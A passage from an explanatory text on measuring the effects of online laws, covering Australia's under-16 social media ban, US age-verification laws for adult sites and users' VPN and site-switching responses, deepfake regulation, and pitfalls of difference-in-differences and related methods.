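eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered surveys before the law and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. The drop is larger for accounts, which the law restricts, than for use, which it doesn't. In a regression discontinuity study of the planned size, a 10-point fall in daily use would usually have gone unnoticed.

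These are before-and-after figures, and the children were several months older at the second survey. Since older children use social media more, the true effect may be larger than the measured fall. But children may have been less willing to admit to having an account when the regulator was asking. The full evaluation started with 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, so it probably includes several hundred 16-year-olds who could serve as a comparison group, but the early report leaves out everyone who had reached 16 by the second survey.

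*Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a different group of children. In total, 375 parent-child pairs, with children aged 10 to 15, began the first survey before the law started. The researchers will repeat the survey until April or May 2027 and look for a change in trend, a design called an interrupted time series. They are also collecting phone screenshots. Because all the children were under 16 at the start, the study can't easily separate the law's effects from those of growing up. By the last survey, the oldest will also have passed the cutoff.

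Some experts have drawn stronger conclusions than these studies allow. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that Barnes and colleagues' findings and other Australian studies all point to the conclusion that "a simple ban is ineffective".

The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, disagrees. It argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that platforms barely used the checks, so nobody has properly tested the law. In Barnes and colleagues' data, only 66% of under-16s who still used restricted platforms had encountered any age check. The most common check was a question about their age, which is not enough on its own under the regulator's guidance.

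The association's members would profit from stricter checks, but the regulator's survey supports the association's main point. Of the children who still had an account, 50.2% said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. eSafety concludes that the conditions for the policy to work are not yet in place. Platforms had nonetheless removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. That is a count of accounts rather than children, and one child can have several.

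Both sides can be right because they are discussing different effects. Barnes and colleagues estimated the intention-to-treat effect, which includes the effect of platforms failing to enforce the law. A government deciding whether to copy the Australian law as it operated in early 2026 needs that estimate, although it is too imprecise to help much. The estimate shows little about what the same age limit would do if every platform checked ages properly. Barnes and colleagues planned another follow-up for December 2026, and if platforms have tightened their checks by then, it will measure the effect of a different treatment under the same law.

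## When users and websites get around the rule

Even if a platform enforces a rule strictly, the rule may change little, because users can disguise their location or switch to another site. Websites usually infer a visitor's location from their internet address, which a VPN can disguise. A website based abroad may ignore the law if it decides that the state has no practical way to punish it, and users of the sites that obey can then switch to it.

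These responses weaken a law, and they also distort the data that researchers use to study it. Suppose people in two equally large states each spend 100 hours a week on site A and 50 on site B. One state passes a law. Site A responds by blocking everyone in that state, and site B ignores it. Of the 100 hours on site A, 40 continue through VPNs that make the users appear to be in the other state, 30 move to site B, and 30 stop. The law has cut the total by 30 hours, but the difference-in-differences estimate depends on the data:

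| Estimated change in weekly hours (invented figures) | Site A only | Both sites |
|---|---|---|
| Users placed by internet address | −140 | −110 |
| Users placed by where they live | −60 | −30 |

The figure of −140 implies a loss greater than all the time people in the state ever spent on site A, because each VPN hour counts twice, as a loss in the state with the law and as a gain in the comparison state. Real VPN users appear to be in many states and countries, so the comparison group gains less, but their hours are still missing from the total for the state with the law. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026), a difference-in-differences study of a Google intervention, describes this bias, in which an American user may appear to be in Norway, a comparison country.

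VPNs can also give researchers an inaccurate picture of what a website shows in other countries. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) compared VPN connections with local ones in five countries and found significant differences on 61% of 1,157 websites in at least one country. VPNs made almost no difference in the United States and Germany, but in India websites loaded about three times as much content over a VPN as over a local connection.

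### How adult websites responded to age verification laws

The best evidence on all these responses comes from the 25 US state laws that require adult websites to verify users' ages with something like a government ID or a credit card, rather than a box saying "I am over 18." The first took effect in Louisiana in January 2023.

Age checks that require a government ID put many adults off. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues asked 1,635 adults to prove their age before they could see R-rated content. When a checkbox was enough, 99% completed the check, but only 23% to 27% did so when it required a government ID.

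The largest adult websites took opposite approaches. Pornhub, whose parent company Aylo is based in Canada, blocked all visitors, adults included, in nearly every state with a law. It stayed open in Louisiana, where a third-party service checks visitors' ages. XVideos and XNXX, which belong to a Czech company, ignored the laws, as did many smaller sites. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age checks on fewer than 15% of self-described adult sites in Georgia and Texas, although their crawler may have missed some checks, such as those that appear only after a login.

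### A panel that records where people live

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses data from Comscore, which compensates people, often with free software, for installing a program that records their browsing. The data include the time and length of every website visit on 554,866 phones, tablets and computers from January 2022 to December 2024.

Comscore locates each device using information its owner gave, and turning on a VPN doesn't change that information. Its program also keeps recording visits made through a VPN, so a Texan who uses one to reach Pornhub still counts as a Texan visiting Pornhub. The match to states is imperfect because Comscore divides the country into 210 markets, some of which cross state lines. Brown and colleagues assigned each market to the state where most of its population lives.

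The outcome is the number of minutes a device spends on a site each week. Most devices (66%) never visited an adult website, and the 11.5% that used such sites most account for about 95% of the total time in the data. The estimates therefore mainly describe heavy users and show little about how many people stopped visiting.

### The stacked event study

Brown and colleagues stacked panels, so they never compare a new adopter with a state that already had a block. Each of the 15 treated states has its own dataset, which runs from 16 weeks before Pornhub blocked the state to 8 weeks after. The comparison devices are in states that Pornhub had not blocked by the end of that window. The regression for device i in week t of dataset k is:

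Y(i,t,k) = α(i,k) + γ(t,k) + Σ β(τ) × treated(i,k) × [week t is τ weeks from the block] + ε(i,t,k)

α and γ are the device and week constants. β(τ) is the difference between treated and comparison devices τ weeks from the block, relative to the week before it.

Brown and colleagues dated treatment from when Pornhub blocked a state, not from when the law took effect. In most states the two dates are days apart, but Texas's law took effect in September 2023 and Pornhub blocked the state only in March 2024, after the state's attorney general had sued its parent company. Using the September date would have counted six months of open access as treatment. For Louisiana, which Pornhub never blocked, they used the law's effective date. The study therefore mostly estimates the effect of the largest site leaving a state, which may differ from the effect of an age check that adults can pass.

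The study summarises its weekly estimates by comparing three periods with the four weeks before the block: weeks 16 to 5 before it, the first four weeks after it (weeks 0 to 3), and weeks 4 to 8. The earliest period tests whether trends already differed between the treated and comparison states. Relative to the comparison states, devices in the treated states spent 0.05 minutes a week less on Pornhub in that period than in the last four weeks before the block. The difference is statistically significant, so use was already rising slightly faster in the treated states. This difference is small compared with the later fall of 0.76 minutes, and if the rise would have continued without the block, the true fall caused by the block would be slightly larger than estimated.

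The earlier trend matters more for all adult websites together. Time on them was 0.13 minutes lower in the earliest period than in the baseline weeks just before the block. This difference is not statistically significant, but it is about a quarter of the estimated fall of 0.50 minutes. If people visited more in those last weeks because they had heard a block was coming, those weeks are a poor baseline. Measured against the earliest period, the fall is 0.37 minutes, or about 6% instead of 8%.

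### Where 100 hours went

Between weeks 4 and 8, time on Pornhub was 54% lower than it would have been without the block. Time on XVideos was 33% higher, and time on XNXX was 20% higher. Total time on adult websites fell by 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 11%.

Brown and colleagues then divided the 25 most-used adult sites into those that restricted access in states with a law and those that did not. This table shows average minutes per device per week. The fall for complying sites other than Pornhub is the total fall for complying sites minus Pornhub's fall.

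| Sites | Before the block | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | −0.76 | 0.64 |
| Other complying sites | 0.99 | −0.22 | 0.77 |
| Non-complying sites | 2.29 | +0.49 | 2.78 |
| All 25 | 4.68 | −0.49 | 4.19 |

Dividing by the 4.68 minutes before the block gives the result for every 100 hours:

- About 50 hours were already on sites that never complied (2.29 ÷ 4.68 = 49%). Brown and colleagues assume that the laws gave nobody a reason to leave these sites.
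- About 30 hours stayed on complying sites after they restricted access ((0.64 + 0.77) ÷ 4.68 = 30%). Brown and colleagues attribute these to VPNs.
- About 10 hours moved to non-complying sites, which is the increase there (0.49 ÷ 4.68 = 10%).
- About 10 hours were no longer spent on any of the 25 sites (0.49 ÷ 4.68 = 10%). They did not move to smaller adult sites either, because time on those did not change detectably.

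These are changes in average time, and nobody tracked whether individuals moved their hours from one site to another. Some people may have quit while others watched more.

The last 10 hours may also include time that people now spend watching pornography elsewhere. Comscore does not class Reddit or the subscription site OnlyFans as adult websites. Brown and colleagues' estimated changes in time on TikTok, Reddit and Twitter/X add up to less than half of the drop in time on adult sites. Most of their estimates for other websites are imprecise.

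### Is the remaining time really VPN use?

Comscore does not record whether a device is using a VPN. Brown and colleagues infer VPN use because, after Pornhub blocked the treated states, people there still spent 46% as much time on it as before. They considered whether some of that time came from people opening the page announcing the block, but such visits should fade as people learn about it, and time on Pornhub did not keep falling week after week. Comscore might also have placed some devices in the wrong state, but Brown and colleagues judged the results to be stable when they kept only markets with more than 80% of their population in one state.

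In the second check, which uses a stricter sample, time on Pornhub fell by 0.82 minutes from a baseline of 1.35, leaving 40% of the original time instead of 46%. Some of the apparent VPN use therefore probably came from people who lived across a state line and never lost access. Some of this error may remain, because even the stricter sample allows up to a fifth of a market's population to live in another state.

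The inference is weaker for the other complying sites, where 0.77 of the 0.99 minutes continued, which is more than half of the 30 hours. Some of these sites let adults in after an age check, and those adults don't need a VPN. Pornhub accounts for 59% of time on complying sites by Brown and colleagues' own figures, but they call its share the "vast majority" and so consider the age-check problem unimportant.

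They also classified the sites partly by checking which ones restricted access in May 2026, although the browsing data end in December 2024. Sites gained a new reason to comply in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld Texas's law 6–3 (*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*). If a site began checking ages only after that ruling, its 2024 visitors were using an open site, but the accounting treats them as VPN users.

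About 14 of the 30 hours were on Pornhub, where the evidence for VPN use is fairly strong. The other 16 could be VPN use, legal access or late compliance by the site. The estimate that 10 hours disappeared is more reliable than the breakdown of the remaining hours because it doesn't depend on how the researchers classified the sites.

### What search data can show

Google Trends publishes how often people in each state search for a term. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, applied generalised synthetic control to these data for January 2022 to October 2024. The study later appeared in a journal as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026). Over the three months after a law took effect, searches changed as follows:

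| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| porn | +4.3% |

Lang and colleagues registered their main method and predictions in advance, then produced 3,200 estimates with different methods, periods and definitions of treatment. The estimates pointed in the predicted direction 98% of the time for Pornhub, 98.6% for XVideos, 80.9% for VPNs and 100% for "porn". All the exceptions came from using the date the laws passed instead of the date they took effect.

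The direction of these changes is convincing, but their size is hard to interpret. Google scales each term separately, setting its busiest week to 100, so the 48% rise for XVideos can't simply be subtracted from the 51% fall for Pornhub. Lang and colleagues estimate that Pornhub had about three times as many searches as XVideos. On that estimate, for every 100 searches for the two sites, Pornhub lost about 38 and XVideos gained about 12, a net fall of about 26%.

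In the Comscore data, time spent fell by 54% on Pornhub, 19% on Pornhub and XVideos together, and 8% on all adult websites. A study that counted only Pornhub would overstate the percentage fall in total viewing time almost sevenfold.

Search data also don't capture visits by people who use a bookmark or type the address. Lang and colleagues found that worldwide searches for the two sites closely tracked estimated visits over five years (correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos), but this doesn't show that the relationship holds inside one state after a block. Google also locates searchers by internet address, so its figures for a state leave out some residents who turned on a VPN.

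Searches for VPNs are a particularly poor guide to how long people use them. A Google Trends analysis by the Phoenix Center, a policy think tank, found that the rise in these searches lasted about 20 weeks, while a rise in searches for "free porn" did not fade. Someone who has installed a VPN doesn't need to search for one again, so the decline in VPN searches doesn't show that people stopped using them.

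Data on VPN use itself are more informative. After the United Kingdom introduced mandatory age checks in July 2025, the number of daily VPN app users doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. If Americans behaved the same way, the 30 hours would shrink after the eight weeks that Brown and colleagues studied.

### What website traffic can show

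Other studies use estimates of total visits to each website. One by Agarwal and colleagues (2026), as described by Brown and colleagues, compares visits to 24 popular adult sites in five treated and ten comparison states. It also finds that users moved to non-complying sites and that total visits fell. Covering many sites avoids the error of looking only at Pornhub. But if the traffic company locates visitors by internet address, VPN users appear to have left the state, and the estimated fall in total visits is too large. The data also don't track individuals, so they can't show whether the people who left one site are the same people who arrived at another.

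The same problem affects the figures that websites publish about themselves. According to TechRadar's *The age verification effect*, Pornhub told the BBC that its UK visits had fallen by 77% since the checks began. Pornhub's count can't show how many of the missing visitors went to other sites or came back through a VPN.

Traffic data are easier to interpret when a user's location does not affect what they can access. In *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, Madio, Mitchell and colleagues studied Pornhub's removal of all videos from unverified users, about 80% of its library. They used daily estimates of the number and length of visits to 48 adult sites in eight countries. Pornhub's traffic fell by 41% within a month, and competing sites absorbed much of it. A VPN could not bring back the deleted videos, so hidden locations do not complicate this measure of switching between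 sites.

### Adults, private browsing and minors

The Comscore panel excludes private browsing. Brown and colleagues argue that this affects whom the results describe but does not bias them, because private browsing doesn't hide a visitor's location and so can't be used to get around the block. They also found no increase in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine marketed for privacy, but that is only indirect evidence about private browsing. People who browse adult sites in private mode may be more or less likely than others to have a VPN. The panel is also mostly desktop computers (87%), whereas about 92% of Pornhub's US visits come from mobile devices.

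A bigger limitation is that the laws aim to protect children, but the panel contains only adults' devices. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of the effect on children and found two conflicting results. Adult-site use fell less among 18- to 24-year-olds than among 25- to 44-year-olds (P = 0.045), apparently because young adults used VPNs more. If teenagers resemble young adults, the laws affected them less than they affected most adults. But on desktop computers, use fell more in households with children than in those without (P = 0.026), which could mean that children using a family computer were more likely to stop, or that parents respond differently from other adults. Brown and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and either result could be due to chance because both P-values are close to 0.05 and there were many subgroup comparisons.

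Direct evidence on minors comes from the United Kingdom. For *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the government, BMG Research asked 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 how they deal with age checks of every kind, including simple tick boxes. Of these children, 37% had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check, and 10% had got past a check by changing their apparent location. Among the American adults, by contrast, VPNs appear to account for more hours than switching does. The two results are not directly comparable, because the survey counts children who have ever done these things, while Brown and colleagues measure time. Children may also under-report what they do, especially as the survey reached most of them through their parents.

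Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) avoids that problem by tracking the devices of children aged 8 to 14. Of the pornography services they visited, 47% had no age checks. About 7% of the children visited at least one service with checks, and 4% visited only services with checks, and spent little time on them. Ofcom concludes that checks work on the sites that use them but not yet across the whole system, because users move to sites without them. The tracking ran from October 2025 to March 2026, after the checks became mandatory, so it cannot show how much children's viewing changed.

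## Why laws are not adopted at random

Even if nobody avoids a law by using a VPN or switching sites, an estimate of its effect can be wrong, because legislatures choose which laws to pass and when, and their reasons often affect the outcome too. Athey and Imbens call random adoption dates a very strong assumption. They show that data on outcomes and adoption dates alone can never contradict it, so researchers need other evidence of why each place legislated.

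### Legislatures respond to conditions

Besley and Case (2000) argue in *Unnatural Experiments?* that if states make policy in response to their own economic and political conditions, researchers need to identify and control for those conditions. Their example is workers' compensation, which pays employees who are injured at work. A state might raise these payments because its economy is booming, and researchers making a simple comparison would then mistake the boom's effect on jobs for an effect of the payments.

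Besley and Case compared difference-in-differences with a method that uses political variables as instruments. An instrument is something that influences whether a law passes but has no other connection to the outcome. *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments?* uses the timing of state elections as an instrument to study state taxes on cigarettes and beer. Legislators may avoid raising taxes just before an election, but the election calendar shouldn't otherwise affect how much people smoke. For both products, this method gave estimates quite different from the usual ones. An instrument fails if it affects the outcome in any other way. For example, an election that leads to a new privacy law may also lead to a bigger budget for the agency that investigates fraud.

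Comparisons between states can mislead when states that lean toward different parties adopt different laws and also have different economies. Roth and colleagues point out that Democratic-leaning states were more likely to expand Medicaid and may also have experienced different economic shocks. They suggest comparing states with a similar partisan lean, which helps only with differences that researchers can measure.

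States also copy their neighbours' laws. Neighbours often share employers, news media and regional recessions, so a local event can look like the effect of a law they both passed. The most similar comparison state may also be about to pass the law.

Sometimes a government deliberately picks promising places to try out a policy. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) cites a database of the Chinese central government's policy experiments, in which the trial sites were consistently better off than other places. Difference-in-differences removes any constant advantage the trial sites have. But if better-off places also gain more from a policy, the estimate will be right for the trial sites and too high for the rest of the country.

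### A law passed after a scandal

Suppose a state normally has 100 data breaches a year. One year it has 140, the breaches get heavy news coverage, and the legislature passes a security law. The next year the state has 100 again, while other states have 100 in both years. The law's estimated effect is (100 − 140) − (100 − 100) = −40 breaches, even though the law did nothing and breaches returned to their usual level.

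One possible fix is to compare the state with others that also had 140 breaches that year but passed no law. Most of those states also had a bad year and will fall back to 100, so the estimate is correctly zero. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) recommends a similar fix, controlling for past outcomes in the regression. In its simulations, even a weak link between past outcomes and adoption could cause substantial bias, which did not disappear with more years of data.

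But the fix can create the error it is meant to remove. Roth and colleagues describe a result by Daw and Hatfield, who studied treated and comparison groups with permanently different levels and the same trend. If the state always has 140 breaches a year, the states that match it are still mostly ordinary ones after a bad year. They fall back and it doesn't, so the law seems to have caused 40 extra breaches. This table shows the estimated effect of a law that does nothing:

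| Invented figures | Compared with ordinary states | Compared with states that also had 140 |
|---|---|---|
| State that normally has 100 and had one bad year | −40 | 0 |
| State that always has 140 | 0 | +40 |

Several years of earlier data can show which kind of state it is, but not whether a sudden rise would have lasted. If the extra 40 breaches came from a criminal group that had started targeting the state's hospitals, they might have continued for years, and the law could have caused the fall to 100. The best evidence would come from states that had a similar scandal and nearly passed the same law but didn't for an unrelated reason, such as the end of the legislative session, though there are rarely many such states.

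### Several changes at once

The Take It Down Act is a US federal law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, after which it was almost certain to become law. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for deepfake pornography, shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently stopped serving it.

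*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, treats the vote and the shutdown as one event. They collected posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, and two other sites that they don't name, from November 2024 to September 2025. For the sections of each site where people share or request deepfakes, they built a synthetic control from sections for other kinds of sexual content. The design assumes that the event didn't affect those other sections. This table shows the average weekly difference over the 23 weeks after the vote. A newly active contributor is someone who posts after at least two months without posting.

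| Section | Outcome | Difference per week | Placebo p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
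| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for a deepfake. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved between sites and did not fall.

Two other events happened in the same weeks. The UK's Online Safety Act required websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content by 16 March, and 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers reran the Website A analysis with 16 March as the start date and got similar differences, 763 posts and 103 contributors a week. They say that they can't tell whether users were anticipating the American law or responding to the British one, and that "our design cannot isolate individual effects". Yet their summaries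 for Website B and 4chan say that the passage of the American law increased posting, which the design can't show.

Users moving from MrDeepfakes may not explain all of the growth either. An extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks is about 2,560 people on Website A alone, although some may be counted twice. Only 1,880 people had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepfakes. Some of the newcomers may have visited MrDeepfakes without posting there. But better and cheaper AI tools could also have drawn people to the deepfake sections without any law or shutdown. Website B had only recently introduced its "AI-generated" label, so some of the growth there may come from users starting to apply it.

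The shutdown biases the estimate if the service provider dropped MrDeepfakes for reasons unrelated to the Act, but if the Act prompted the decision, the shutdown is part of the Act's effect and belongs in the estimate. A link between the Act and the provider's decision remains unconfirmed. The same question arose in 2018, when two large sex advertising sites closed within two weeks of Congress passing a pair of anti-trafficking bills.

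The best way to separate the effects of simultaneous changes is to find people whom only one of them affected. Suppose the data showed where users live, and after both events weekly posts rose by 70 among Americans and by 100 among an equal number of Canadians. If the shutdown affected both groups equally and the Act affected only Americans, the Act would have reduced Americans' weekly posts by 30. When both changes affect exactly the same people on nearly the same date, no statistical method can separate their effects.

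### Many people, few jurisdictions

A study of state laws may have data on millions of people, but people in the same state share its economy, weather and news. In the model that Roth and colleagues describe, the random error in a state's average has two parts:

variance of the state average = variance of shocks to the whole state + (variance between people ÷ number of people)

Suppose statewide events move the share of people using a service by about 2 percentage points in a typical year, and the standard deviation between individuals is 50 points. With 10,000 people, the standard error of the state average is about 2.06 points, and with a million people it is still 2.00. A regression that treats everyone as independent would give standard errors of 0.5 and 0.05 points.

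Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2002), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, tested how often a law that never existed would appear to affect wages. They took survey data on the wages of American women from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 states at random, and pretended that a law had started there in a random year between 1985 and 1995. They repeated this at least 200 times. An invented law should appear to have a significant effect at the 5% level about 5% of the time. When they treated each woman as an independent observation, it appeared to have one 67.5% of the time.

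Allowing for shocks that women in the same state share in the same year helps, but the rate can still reach 45%, because a state with unusually high wages one year tends to have them the next. Twenty years of data on a state therefore hold much less information than 20 independent observations. In a simple model with a long series, the regression understates the variance by this ratio:

reported variance ÷ true variance = (1 − ρλ) ÷ (1 + ρλ)

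Here ρ is the correlation between one year's unexplained outcome and the next year's, and λ is the same correlation for the variable indicating whether the law applies. That variable hardly changes, so λ is high. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the ratio is 0.38, so the reported standard error is 62% of the true one. A law with no effect would then appear statistically significant about 23% of the time. In the wage data ρ was 0.51, but the correlation faded more slowly over time than this model assumes, which makes the problem worse.

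The usual solution is to cluster standard errors by jurisdiction, which allows for any pattern of correlation within a state, including across years. Roth and colleagues recommend clustering at the level at which places independently receive the treatment, which for state laws is the state. The EU adopted the GDPR once for all its members, so counting each country as a separate adopter exaggerates the evidence.

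Clustered standard errors work well with around 50 states, about half of which adopt the law, but fail when only one or two places do. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated one to five treated units and 100 untreated ones, with a treatment that did nothing. A standard test at the 5% level found an effect 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two and 15% with five. With one treated unit, the regression fits that unit's outcome exactly, so the formula treats it as having no random error. The same happens in difference-in-differences with one treated jurisdiction and clustered standard errors, and Alvarez and colleagues advise against reporting those standard errors.

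Alternative methods have to estimate random error from other data. A researcher can use the untreated jurisdictions, which assumes that outcomes in the treated one are about as volatile. This is doubtful if, for example, the treated state is much smaller. Using the treated jurisdiction's own earlier years requires many years of data and assumes that its volatility hasn't changed.

Bertrand and colleagues prefer the placebo calculation familiar from synthetic control. When several places have the law, the researcher repeats the estimate for every other way of assigning it to that many places, and the limit on the p-value becomes:

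smallest possible p-value = 1 ÷ number of possible assignments

If only one of 20 places adopts the law, the p-value can't fall below 0.05. If two adopt it, there are 190 possible pairs, and the minimum falls to about 0.005. A second adopter therefore helps far more than a larger population in the first.

The deepfake study had ten sections of 4chan to compare, so its p-value of 0.100 was the lowest possible. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because it reached that minimum, although it isn't significant by the usual standard.

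The calculation also assumes that every assignment was equally likely. If states adopt laws after bad years, the real assignment was more likely than the others, and a small p-value may only show that the state had just had a bad year.

### Tests for earlier trends

Most studies check whether the treated and comparison groups moved together before the law. This check can reveal that a state was already improving, but it can't rule out a change that begins at the same time as the law. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with children's height. Boys and girls grow at about the same rate until about age 13, when boys pull ahead. Bar mitzvahs also happen at 13, but they don't cause the difference in height.

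The test can also miss real differences in trends. Suppose a law does nothing, but the treated group is drifting steadily away from the comparison group, just fast enough for the test to detect the drift half the time. If the estimates before and after the law are equally precise, the same drift will also produce a statistically significant "effect" half the time. *Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) reports simulations based on papers in leading economics journals, in which drifts that the test would detect only half the time often caused errors as large as the estimated effects.

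Passing the pre-trends test can make the error worse. If the treated group is already drifting upwards, the studies that pass are often those where a chance dip just before the law hid the drift. Researchers usually measure the law's effect from that same period, so the dip makes the later rise look even bigger.

### Limits on how far trends may diverge

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the yes-or-no test with a range of estimates. They allow the trends to diverge after the law, but only by a multiple M of the largest divergence in any earlier period:

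divergence after the law ≤ M × largest divergence before it

Suppose the estimated effect of a privacy law is −8 trackers per website, and the largest earlier divergence was 2 trackers. If M is 1, the true effect is between −10 and −6. If M is 2, it is between −12 and −4. The range reaches zero when M is 4, the breakdown value. The full method also widens the range to account for sampling error.

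The same idea gives a rough reading of Brown and colleagues' estimates for adult websites. Time on all adult websites differed by 0.13 minutes a week in the early comparison and fell by 0.50 after the block, so the trends would need to diverge nearly four times as much as before to explain the whole fall. For Pornhub, the early difference was 0.05 minutes and the fall was 0.76, so the trends would need to diverge about 15 times as much. These ratios ignore sampling error, which matters especially for the 0.13, but the evidence for a fall is clearly much stronger for Pornhub than for adult websites overall.

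Researchers can't tell from the data which value of M is reasonable. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method so that they can use the average earlier divergence instead of the largest, but they have to justify that choice too. Small divergence before the law is also a poor guide to what happens afterward if a recession or a scandal coincides with the law. Roth and colleagues note that a breakdown value of 2 isn't reassuring if the law took effect at the start of an unusually deep recession.

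The original method also treats any divergence before the law as a sign of different trends, even if people were reacting early. On Website A, the divergence that began in March could be users reacting early to the Act. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* calculates ranges that allow for both explanations. One version assumes that if the two groups moved together before the law, there was neither an early reaction nor a difference in trends, so it misses cases where the two cancelled each other out.

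### A third difference

Some laws cover only certain people or firms in a jurisdiction, which gives researchers another comparison group. Suppose a state's privacy law exempts small websites:

| Invented change in trackers per website | Large websites | Small websites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| State without it | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Comparing only the large websites gives −10 − (−2) = −8. But small websites in the state with the law also lost more trackers than those in the other state, so something besides the law may have reduced tracking there. A triple difference subtracts the gap between large and small websites in the other state from the same gap in the state with the law, which gives −6 − (−1) = −5. It assumes that, without the law, the gap would have changed by the same amount in both states. This is a weaker assumption than parallel trends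 for the large websites alone.

A triple difference can't remove the effect of an event that hits only the covered group in the state with the law, such as a scandal at a large local firm. It also fails if the law affects the exempt group. In *Three's a crowd*, De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026) studied tax credits for firms in certain industries around the ports of Campania, in southern Italy. They estimate that employment rose by 6.8% in eligible firms and by 3.8% in nearby firms in other industries. An ordinary triple difference would subtract the second figure from the first and give an estimate of about 3%.

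When users switch from covered websites to others, comparing the two groups overstates the law's effect on total viewing. In Brown and colleagues' data, time on complying adult sites fell by 0.98 minutes a week and time on non-complying sites rose by 0.49. Treating the non-complying sites as unaffected would give an estimated fall of 1.47 minutes, three times the actual fall of 0.49 in total viewing. De Nicolò and colleagues propose a model that estimates both the law's effect and the spillover, but it assumes that the spillover stays within the jurisdiction that has the law.

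### Outcomes the law should not affect

A breach notification law should not change the number of car thefts. If car thefts fall along with identity theft when states adopt such a law, a general fall in crime or a change in how people report it may explain both. For an age-verification law, time spent on weather websites could serve as a similar check.

A placebo outcome has to respond to the suspected cause but not to the law, and such outcomes are often hard to find. Data on car thefts would show a general fall in crime, but not that the state had an unusually bad year for data breaches just before adopting the law. A non-significant result for car thefts is also weak evidence if the estimate is imprecise, because the test has low power, like a test for earlier trends.

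### Plans fixed before the law starts

A researcher who tries three possible start dates and four comparison groups has 12 estimates to choose from. If the law has no effect and the estimates are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. In practice the estimates overlap, so the chance is lower but still well above 5%.

A public analysis plan limits this freedom by specifying the outcome, dates, comparison group and method. It is most convincing when researchers file it before the law starts, because the data from after that date don't exist yet. If the law is already in force, they may have seen the data or read other studies of the law. Reporting many alternative analyses alongside the planned one, as Lang and colleagues did for age-verification laws, shows readers how much the results depend on these choices.

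Planning an analysis in advance doesn't fix a bad comparison. If the treated state was about to recover from a scandal anyway, the recovery will show up in the planned analysis as an effect of the law. Researchers also can't plan for events they don't expect. Nobody writing a plan for the Take It Down Act in January 2025 would have known that 4chan would go offline for 11 days in April, or that MrDeepfakes would close a week after the vote. Researchers can change the analysis and report both versions, but readers then have to judge whether the change was justified.

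## Why a firm applies one jurisdiction's rule everywhere

A law can affect places it doesn't cover if firms that must follow it in one market choose to follow it in others too. Whether they do depends largely on what the alternatives cost.

### Four responses to a stricter rule

In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter imagines a firm that sells plastic widgets in two neighbouring jurisdictions, East Atlantica and Columbiana. East Atlantica decides that plastic is a health risk and requires steel, which costs more. Columbiana still allows plastic, and its consumers won't pay extra for steel. The firm can sell steel widgets in East Atlantica and plastic ones in Columbiana, sell steel widgets in both, or leave East Atlantica.

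Technology firms have responded to a jurisdiction's rules by changing their product only there, by adopting one policy everywhere, and by withdrawing. After a 2018 change in European rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to limit its Autopilot system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Google and Facebook announced in spring 2018 that their new GDPR privacy policies would apply worldwide. Pornhub withdrew from nearly every US state that required age checks.

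A firm can also apply some parts of a law everywhere and others only where the law requires them. Facebook had one privacy policy for everyone, but it turned on facial recognition automatically only for users outside the EU.

The fourth option is to rearrange the product so that the rule no longer covers it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", because it lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They describe three ways to do it:

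- Leave the law's scope. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar traits that did not legally count as genetically modified.
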